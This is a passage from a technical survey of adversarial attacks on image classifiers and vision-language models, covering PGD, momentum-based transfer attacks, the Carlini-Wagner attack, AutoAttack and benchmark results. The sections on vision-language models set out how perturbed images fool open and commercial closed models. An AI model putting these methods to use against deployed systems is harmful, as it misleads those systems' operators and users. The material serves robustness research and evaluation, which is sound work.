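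MNIST results were much better. At a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. With 40 steps and a single start, accuracy was 93.2%. The network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each did little more than ignore pixels below a brightness threshold, so small changes to a black background had no effect. This seems to explain part of the success on MNIST, but colour photographs don't divide as cleanly into bright and dark pixels.

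The method needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, they predicted the same class for every image, although the same designs learned the task well from ordinary images. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, later work found that the protection holds mainly against the type of attack used in training.

PGD training also takes much more computation, because seven attack steps before each weight update mean about eight passes through the network instead of one. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples on ImageNet and saw no benefit. They suspected that much larger models might be necessary. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports the first PGD training at that scale, using 53 machines, including three held in reserve, with one P100 graphics processor each.

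### PGD on vision-language models

PGD is still the usual first white-box test in 2025 and 2026, often on vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. The number of steps has grown much larger. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses 100 steps at a budget of 1/255 and 500 at 8/255. The original BIM rule would give 10 steps at 8/255.

That attack needs no correct answer because it maximises the distance between the vision encoder's outputs for the altered and clean images. The random start is essential here because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so BIM, which starts there, could never take its first step.

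Other attacks backpropagate the gradient through the whole model, from the text through the language model and the vision encoder to the pixels. Their loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to each word of a reference answer. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used this method to attack LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that joins CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, to a language model. They ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step length and forms part of AutoAttack, on 500 images from each dataset.

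An attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered LLaVA's captioning score on COCO photographs from 121.3 to 12.9 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. LLaVA's average accuracy on four question-answering datasets fell from 54.6% to 14.0%. A stronger attack at 8/255 tried several reference answers, then attacked the images on which it had failed again at higher numerical precision. This lowered the caption score to 1.6 and the accuracy to zero.

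Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, report much milder effects. On 500 questions from the VQA v2 dataset, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B fell only from 87.4% to 79.0% at 8/255. Malik and colleagues measured a drop from 75.5% to 26.3% for the smaller 7B model on the same dataset and budget. Model size may explain some of the gap, as may Fox and colleagues' lenient scoring, which accepted any answer that contained a correct one or formed part of it. But the main reason is probably that their attack was weaker, since they used between 5 and 30 steps and had little computing time for tuning.

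Their own results support this. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Some questions can be guessed without seeing the image, but an unconstrained attack should lower accuracy further.

Fox and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and concluded that it might be more robust than LLaVA, because its accuracy fell less at large budgets. The evidence for this is thin. Llama scored 42.8% on clean images, far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of how Fox and colleagues set it up. At 8/255 it lost 9.8 points, nearly a quarter of its correct answers, while LLaVA lost about a tenth. Llama also scored higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, although every image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points may explain some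 of the increase, but the increase also suggests that the attack was not finding the most damaging images.

A PGD result therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness, which a better search can lower, particularly when a defence involves randomness. *PDA* (2026) protects vision-language models partly by rephrasing questions at random. It first tests this defence with standard PGD at 2/255, then raises the budget to 8/255. It then adds attacks adapted to the defence, because ordinary PGD computes its gradient through a single random version of the question and may miss the others.

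In experiments by Malik and colleagues, PGD training also helped these models, but only when the image encoder had already been trained on adversarial images. They trained LLaVA on images from a three-step PGD attack. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this reduced average question-answering accuracy on clean images from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the strong attack still reduced accuracy to zero. An encoder trained on a web-scale collection of adversarial images paired with text gave 25.9% accuracy under the strong attack on its own, and PGD training raised this to 30.2%.

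Adding random noise to the image before LLaVA processed it undid much of the attack on the undefended model. Accuracy recovered from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attack averaged its loss over many noisy copies. The noise offered no such protection against a fully white-box attacker who adapted to it.

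## Momentum: making an attack carry over to other models

Taking more steps can make an attack transfer less well from a surrogate to a black-box target. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3 with one to ten steps of BIM. With one step, which is the same as FGSM, the images fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and its successor, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time. With ten steps, the success rate rose to 100% on Inception v3 but fell to 22.8% on Inception v4.

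"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" describes BIM's adversarial examples as overfitting the surrogate model, by analogy with a network that memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. BIM follows each bend in the surrogate's loss surface, including bends that other models do not share. FGSM's single long step "underfits" even the surrogate.

The momentum iterative method (MIM, also written MI-FGSM) addresses this problem by using momentum, a standard technique for training networks. With momentum, the optimiser follows a running sum of past gradients rather than only the latest one. The running sum carries it over small bumps and out of poor solutions.

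### The algorithm

For an image x with correct label y, a budget of ε and T steps, MIM works as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered image, with an accumulated gradient g₀ of zero and a step size α of ε/T.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image and divide it by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values.
3. Multiply the accumulated gradient by a decay factor μ and add the result of step 2.
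4. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the accumulated gradient's sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete.

As formulas:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

T steps of size ε/T add up to at most ε, so the attack only has to clip pixels that leave the valid range. The attack divides in step 2 because gradients vary widely in size from step to step, and a single large one could otherwise outweigh the rest.

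If μ is 0, the sum contains only the current gradient, and the method is the same as BIM because dividing a gradient by a positive number does not change its sign. If μ is 1, every past gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at around 1.

Suppose an attacker changes a two-pixel image in steps of one level. The first gradient is (0.6, 0.4) and the second is (0.7, −0.3), and both already have an L1 norm of 1. BIM moves both pixels up, then reverses the second pixel, for a total shift of (+2, 0). With μ at 1, MIM's sum after two steps is (1.3, 0.1). Both entries are positive, so both pixels move up again and the total shift is (+2, +2). If the third gradient is also (0.7, −0.3), the sum becomes (2.0, −0.2) and MIM reverses the second pixel. Momentum therefore delays a change of direction until the newer gradients outweigh the earlier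 ones. A smaller μ shortens the delay. With μ at 0.5, the sum after two steps would be (1.0, −0.1), and MIM would reverse the second pixel at the second step, as BIM does.

On a known model, this delay can weaken the attack. In the curved two-pixel example used for BIM, where the loss changes by 3a + 1.5b − ab, four steps of BIM reach (+4, 0) and raise the loss by 12. Four steps of MIM reach (+4, +2) and raise it by only 7, because MIM starts lowering b one step later.

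### Results on seven networks

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly. The budget was 16 levels out of 255, and BIM and MIM each took 10 steps. When they computed the images on Inception v3, the success rates were:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Three adversarially trained networks |
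|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8–11.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1–7.5% |
| MIM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8–15.2% |

MIM roughly doubled BIM's success on every other network and was no less successful on the source network. It also transferred best from each of the other three source networks tested, and it reduced white-box success by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the handicap in the two-pixel example hardly matters in practice.

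The comparison between FGSM and BIM is less consistent. Images computed with BIM on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 slightly more often than those computed with FGSM (35.8% versus 32.7%), and the same was true of images computed on Inception-ResNet v2. Multi-step attacks therefore tend to overfit, but how much depends on the pair of models.

### Steadier directions or larger changes?

Dong and colleagues offered two explanations for the improvement. The first is that momentum steadies the direction of the attack. Networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each also has its own small exceptional regions near an image. BIM can get trapped in one of these, whereas a steadier path may pass through it. As evidence, they reported that successive perturbations had higher cosine similarity in MIM than in BIM. But a running sum changes slowly by construction, so the higher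 similarity shows that momentum works as designed and doesn't show that steadiness causes transfer.

The other explanation is that MIM's perturbations are larger in L2 norm. Momentum keeps more pixels changing in the same direction until they reach the limit of the budget, whereas pixels that keep reversing end up well inside it. In the two-pixel example, the L2 norm after two steps is 2 for BIM and 2.8 for MIM. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that enlarging a perturbation makes it transfer much better.

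The direction of a perturbation must affect how well it transfers, as well as its size. FGSM's perturbations are about as large as the limit permits, yet they fooled Inception v4 much less often than MIM's. An experiment with an L2 limit showed the same pattern. A single step of the full permitted length fooled Inception v4 41.0% of the time, ten steps without momentum 39.9%, and ten steps with momentum 67.6%, even though the total perturbation with momentum cannot be longer than the single step. Size may still explain why FGSM often transfers better than BIM despite its crude direction.

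### Attacking several models at once

An image that fools several models is more likely to exploit a weakness they share. Dong and colleagues compared making such an image to training a network. In their analogy, the image corresponds to the network and the surrogate models to the training data, and adding models reduces overfitting as adding data does.

They combined K models by averaging their logits, with weights w that sum to 1:

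l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

The attacker applies softmax and the cross-entropy loss to the combined logits, then runs MIM as if there were only one model. The attacker could instead average the models' probabilities or their losses.

A two-class example suggests why averaging logits works better. One model still favours the right class by a logit gap of 10, and the other already favours the wrong class by 2. When the attacker averages logits, a small reduction in either gap has the same effect on the average. When the attacker averages probabilities, the first model's probability for the right class is 0.99995 and barely changes, so the same small change in the second model's gap affects the average more than 2,000 times as much. The gradient therefore points towards fooling a model that is already wrong. Averaging losses makes the imbalance even greater.

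The experimental results support this ordering. When Inception v3 was the hold-out (left out of the ensemble and used as the target), MIM on the other three ordinary networks succeeded 87.9% of the time with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. BIM with averaged logits reached 72.1%. Attacks built on the three Inception networks fooled ResNet-152 less often, at 43.5% for BIM and 69.6% for MIM, probably because its design has less in common with theirs.

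Adversarially trained networks held up better. The three in this study were trained on adversarial images computed on other networks as well as their own, a defence aimed at transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues held out each of the three in turn as the target and ran 20-step attacks on an ensemble of the other six models. BIM succeeded against the target on 9.9% to 18.7% of images and MIM on 23.3% to 40.3%. Each ensemble still included two networks with the same kind of defence as the target, which helped the attacker considerably.

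Targeted attacks transferred far less. Even with a budget of 48 levels, three times as large, MIM run against six models made an ordinary hold-out network choose the intended class only 11.4% to 17.6% of the time. Against adversarially trained networks, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### The 2017 competition

MIM was tested independently in a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a major machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new images. The budget was 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels, and attackers could not query the defences.

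The team that developed MIM won both attack tracks. In the untargeted track, which had 91 final entries, its images fooled the defences 78% of the time on average, compared with 35% for FGSM, the organisers' best baseline. The runner-up was less than one percentage point behind and was much more dependable. It succeeded at least 34.1% of the time against every defence, while the winning attack succeeded only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best.

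The team's attack won the targeted track with a success rate of 40%, twice that of the best baseline. But the team had not seen targeted attacks transfer between models at these budgets, so it attacked several widely used public networks. The 40% therefore probably reflects how many defences were built on such networks.

### Later transfer methods

Much of the later work replaces the single gradient at each step with one that is less specific to the surrogate. One group of methods alters the image before computing the gradient:

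- Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image at each step.
- Translation invariance optimises the perturbation over shifted copies of the image. To save time, the usual implementation computes one gradient and blurs it, which has nearly the same effect.
- Scale invariance averages the gradients of several copies with different pixel intensities.

Other methods change how the attack accumulates gradients. The Nesterov version of MIM computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image, at the point where the accumulated direction would move it. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) instead looked ahead along the previous step's gradient and averaged the gradients at 11 points on that line. In their tests of attacks made on Inception v3 and transferred to Inception v4, MIM succeeded 44.5% of the time, the Nesterov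 version 51.9% and enhanced momentum 72.7%.

Some of that gain comes from extra computation, because enhanced momentum needs 11 gradients per step and MIM needs one. A version that looked ahead in the same direction but used a single gradient reached 60.2%, so the choice of direction also helps. With an ensemble of four ordinary networks, enhanced momentum fooled adversarially trained networks 43.0% to 69.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% to 39.7% for MIM. MIM's rates were close to those Dong and colleagues had achieved with defended networks in the ensemble.

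Papers in this area often compare their attacks with weak competitors, which makes progress hard to judge. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, therefore reran more than a hundred attacks under uniform conditions. For most attacks, they generated the adversarial images on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps for untargeted attacks, and tested them on eight ordinary networks and five defences. ViT, in the table below, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

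| Attack | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| BIM | 17.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| MIM | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| MIM with translation invariance | 38.9% | 15.3% | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| MIM with input diversity | 57.1% | 27.5% | 41.4% | 49.6% |
| Enhanced momentum | 64.3% | 25.2% | 43.6% | 54.7% |
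| MEF, the best gradient method | 91.4% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS, the best input transformation | 98.7% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 91.2% |

The averages overstate how well the weaker attacks transfer because they include the source network, which BIM fools almost every time. Without it, BIM's average falls to 21.7% and MIM's to 33.1%. The success rates against the adversarially trained network are also misleading, because the benchmark counts errors that the network would have made on the clean image. These errors probably account for most of the 40% that even FGSM and BIM achieve. If so, MIM added about one percentage point, and only OPS raised the error rate substantially.

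MEF looks for a flat peak in the loss, where even the lowest loss nearby is high. Its success fits the idea that narrow peaks are specific to individual models. A slight shift in the loss surface between models would move an image off a narrow peak but leave it on a broad one. OPS combines many random transformations of the image with random perturbations.

Translation invariance adds little on average but helps much more against some defences. Against DiffPure, which removes perturbations with an image-generating model, it raised MIM's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%. Translation invariance blurs the gradient, which produces coarser patterns that seem to survive cleaning better than fine ones.

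Targeted transfer remains much weaker, even with 300 steps. The attack with the highest average success rate, 56.6%, made ViT predict the intended class 41.5% of the time. Against four of the five defences, it succeeded on less than 3% of images.

### Closed multimodal models

Researchers now test transfer on commercial vision-language models whose weights are secret. Because these models have no fixed list of classes to target, the attacker picks a target photograph and alters the source image until surrogate vision encoders represent the two images similarly.

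Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five surrogates, including three versions of CLIP, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack compares each image as a whole and also matches groups of patches. It takes 300 steps within a budget of 16/255, and at each step gives more weight to the surrogates on which similarity is rising fastest. To score it, they had the victim model describe both the altered image and the target photograph, then asked GPT-4o to rate the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1, counting a rating of at least 0.5 as a success.

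In August 2026 the attackers tested 1,000 image pairs on each of five commercial models. Their attack succeeded 55.7% to 61.4% of the time on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It averaged 66.7% across the five models, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier method. The attackers reported these figures themselves, but chance resemblance between descriptions explains very little of them, since an older attack, AnyAttack, scored below 1% on each of six other commercial models in the same set-up.

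The threshold matters more, because success rates fall sharply as it gets stricter. A rating of 0.5 means roughly that the description mentions the target's main subject. M-Attack, an earlier method, succeeded on GPT-5.4 21.9% of the time in Jia and colleagues' tests. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 2.1% for the same attack and model at a threshold of 0.8, and 0.2% at 0.9. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack five surrogates and the other test used three.

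A newer attack, in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), succeeded only 3.3% to 12.1% of the time at the 0.9 threshold on standard GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Versions that reason before answering were no safer overall, with success rates of 3.3% to 15.0%. Attackers can often make a closed model misidentify the subject of a picture, but they can rarely make it give the description they want.

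Simple image processing offers limited protection. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, with 100 pairs per model, JPEG compression lowered their attack's average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%.

### What transfer has in common with physical attacks

An attacker relying on transfer does not know the target network, and a physical attacker does not know the lighting or viewpoint, so neither can compute the exact gradient for the prediction they want to change. A perturbation tuned to one model or one set of viewing conditions is therefore likely to fail. Guo and colleagues regard high transferability as a sign that an attack exploits fundamental weaknesses rather than the quirks of one model, and they define physical attacks by their robustness to changes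 in the scene.

The remedies are similar too. Ensembles average over models and input transformations average over versions of the image, so changes that help in only one case tend to cancel out. Some transfer methods also simulate a camera. One in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues pastes the image onto a random 3D object and renders it from a random viewpoint under random lighting before computing the gradient. Jia and colleagues vary brightness and colour balance to simulate changes in exposure and white balance. Both methods use these simulations to fool other models with digital files, without photographing anything.

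In a transfer attack, the victim model receives the file that the attacker made, and any processing afterwards is usually mild. Momentum steadies the search but does not simulate printing or a change of viewpoint, so physical attacks need other techniques as well. AdvHat, an attack on face recognition that uses a printed sticker worn on a hat, used momentum in this supporting role. Some physical patch attacks optimise the patch against several object detectors at once.

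## The Carlini-Wagner attack: searching for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and MIM search for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) instead searches for the smallest change that makes the network choose a particular wrong class, without a preset budget. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 had the same aim, and Carlini and Wagner kept its basic form but replaced most of its parts.

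An attacker who knows the smallest change that fools a network on each image can work out the network's accuracy under attack at any budget. Suppose the smallest changes that work on four images have L2 lengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. The network's accuracy is then 75% at a budget of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget. But finding the smallest change is harder, because the attacker has to flip the label and keep the change small at the same time.

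### Building the L2 attack

For an image x and a target class t, the attacker wants the shortest perturbation δ for which the network assigns t to x + δ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent cannot work with the condition on the label directly, because a label either flips or it doesn't. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or negative when the network chooses t, and added it to the squared distance:

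minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

In the Carlini-Wagner formula, the constant c multiplies the misclassification term instead of the distance, as it did in the L-BFGS formula, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the wrong label.

The function f compares logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The outer maximum stops f from falling further once the target leads by κ, the confidence margin.

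Suppose the logits are 8, 5 and 2 and the target is the second class. The gap is 8 − 5 = 3, so f starts at 3 whether κ is 0 or 5. When the attack has moved the logits to 6.5, 6.5 and 2, f is 0. If κ is 0, f can go no lower, and the attacker can improve the result only by shrinking the perturbation. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until the target leads by 5, for instance at logits of 4, 9 and 2. The target's softmax probability is about 50% when f reaches 0 and 99% when it reaches −5.

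To see what c does, suppose the attacker can change only one pixel, and brightening it by δ reduces the gap of 3 by 10δ. With κ at 0, the attacker minimises δ² + c · max(3 − 10δ, 0). If c is 0.04, the minimum is at δ = 0.2, where the gap is still 1 and the attack fails. If c is 0.06, the minimum is at δ = 0.3, where the two classes tie.

Raising c further doesn't move the minimum in this linear example. In a real network, a large c makes the first steps move quickly towards the target class with almost no regard for distance, so the search ends with a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but less efficiently. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

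The limits on pixel values need separate treatment, because most optimisers have no built-in way to respect them. BIM clips the image after each step, but clipping can disrupt an optimiser that uses momentum, since it moves the image to a point that the optimiser did not choose. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w for each pixel and compute the pixel from it:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

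The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid for any w. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = −3 gives 0.002.

This change of variables is mainly a convenience and adds little to the attack's strength. For random targets on MNIST, the average distortion was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping after every step. Clipping the image only inside the loss function did worse, at 4.11. With this method, a pixel that goes far past the limit has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent cannot bring it back.

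The optimiser is Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent reached equally good solutions but took longer. The attack can start from several random points near the original image to avoid poor local minima.

### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on 1,000 instances. With random targets and the tanh variable, the logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded every time. Cross-entropy had been the usual choice until then, but its average distortion was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin. Three losses computed directly from the softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

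Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line between a clean image and an adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and steep near the decision boundary. The gradient they measured averaged about one millionth near the clean image and one half at the closest adversarial example. To move the image at all, c has to be enormous, which makes it about a million times too large near the boundary. With the logit margin, the slope stays roughly constant, so a single value of c suits the whole search.

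Carlini and Wagner apply this explanation to cross-entropy too, but it fits raw probabilities better. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the probability, which undoes most of the flattening. At logits of 8, 5 and 2, a small increase in the target's logit raises its probability at a rate of only 0.045 but lowers its cross-entropy at a rate of 0.95, close to the margin's rate of 1. This may be why cross-entropy still succeeded every time, but it leaves the extra distortion partly unexplained.

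### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

The choice of loss mattered far more against defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues had proposed shortly before. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T:

1. Train the first network with a high temperature, such as 100.
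2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train the second network on those probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

During training, the second network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, to make up for the division. They stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average total of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

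Multiplying the logits of 8, 5 and 2 by 100 gives 800, 500 and 200. The second class then has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent a positive value smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient through the softmax also becomes zero, and L-BFGS makes no progress. But the difference between the top two logits is 300, and its gradient is 100 times larger than before.

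Distillation had reduced the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but CW succeeded against it on 100% of images under all three norms. The defence did push adversarial examples somewhat further from the original images. For random targets, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this "slightly worse", which understates the increase on CIFAR-10, but 0.60 is still a root-mean-square change of less than three brightness levels per colour value. Raising the distillation temperature did not help, as its correlation with the average distance on MNIST was −0.05.

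Defensive distillation was therefore a weak form of gradient masking. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax would have been enough to make L-BFGS work again. The same correction did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 norm, because the number of altered pixels changes only in jumps. The L0 attack instead runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. It then returns the least useful pixel to its original value, freezes it there and runs the L2 attack again, starting from the previous solution. It stops when the remaining pixels are too few to produce the target class.

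The L-infinity norm causes a different problem. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the norm penalises only the first. Gradient descent reduces the first change while the second grows past it, then the two swap roles, and the search makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10%.

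### Inception v3: distortion, success and cost

The ImageNet test used 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. For the sign-based attacks, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest epsilon that worked. They counted any image that reached the required class as a success, however large the change. The table gives the average distortion of the successful attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the success rate in brackets. DeepFool is an earlier untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats.

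| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, L2 | 0.32 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) | 2.22 (100%) |
| DeepFool, L2 | 0.91 (100%) | – | – |
| CW, L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| One-step sign, L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| Iterative sign, L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

Under L2, CW needed about a third of DeepFool's distortion. Under L-infinity, its advantage depended on the task. CW, the one-step method and the iterative method all needed a change of only about one brightness level to cause some mistake. When the target class was chosen at random, the one-step method almost always failed, but the iterative method succeeded nearly as often as CW with a somewhat larger change.

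Carlini and Wagner write that they could give an image any label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Their averages do not quite support this, since 0.006 and 0.01 correspond to about 1.5 and 2.6 brightness levels, and changing that bit shifts brightness by only one level. Of 89,401 pixels, the L0 attack changed an average of 48 to cause any mistake and 410 to reach a random target.

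The attack is slow. In the comparison of loss functions, the search tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 steps in all, while a typical BIM run takes about ten. Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were 10 times slower than the iterative sign method and typically 10 to 100 times slower than other earlier attacks. They gave no exact times because only some of the programs ran in parallel, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker altering one picture, but it adds up to a lot of computation for a researcher testing dozens of networks on thousands of images.

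### What replaced CW as the standard test

Researchers also adopted the margin loss for fixed-budget attacks. In an untargeted attack on an image of class y, the attacker maximises the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of y. This difference is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a remaining weakness in the margin loss, which is that it depends on the scale of the logits. If the first class is correct, logits of 8, 5 and 2 give a loss of −3. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the loss to −300, although the network makes the same decisions, so an extreme scale could in principle still mask the gradient. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest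 logits, which gives −3/6, or −0.5, at either scale.

They compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Under Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD they introduced, average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW margin and 48.53% with DLR. Most of the improvement came from replacing cross-entropy. DLR's main advantage over the margin is reliability. On individual networks, the margin did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

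AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can reveal when a network seems robust only because it masks them.

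Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence.

AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes the objection that much of its computation is unnecessary. CW is still used as an additional test. For example, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs it alongside AutoAttack.

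Newer minimum-norm attacks find smaller changes than CW, at least when computing time is limited. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest change any of them found, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, the best L-infinity attack, a targeted form of Auto-PGD, scored 97.6%. The weakest implementation of CW's L-infinity version scored 62.5%, slightly below FGSM's 62.9%. Under L2, CW was not among the five best attacks on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

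The limit on passes puts CW at a disadvantage. Most implementations run 10,000 steps for each value of c by default, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the search to fit the limit. But someone testing many defences faces the same limit. Nearly all the leading attacks set the length of a step independently of the size of the gradient, many shorten their steps as they go, and few use Adam.

Cinà and colleagues also found large differences between implementations of the same attack. On ImageNet under L2, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% and the original code scored 36.2%. The library used DLR by default and the original used cross-entropy, so the choice of loss may account for much of the gap.

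In July 2026, some of the same researchers combined minimum-norm attacks into ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). They drew on seven methods, none of them CW. One, a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, reduces its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure, so it finds a small change in one run without searching over c.

They tested the ensembles on 13 defences not used to build them. Under L2, at AutoAttack's standard budgets, even the ensemble requiring the least computation reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13. The largest ensemble lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet network. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more than the ensembles did. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so unlike AutoAttack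 they may miss weaknesses in a defence that obscures its gradients.

The smallest change is also worth knowing because a defence that leads at the standard budget may do much worse at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

### Close to the boundary

The smallest perturbation that works moves the image barely across the decision boundary, because a smaller one would work if the image were any further across. With κ at 0, the target class's logit is only slightly above the highest logit among the other classes, so a slight disturbance in the wrong direction can undo the attack.

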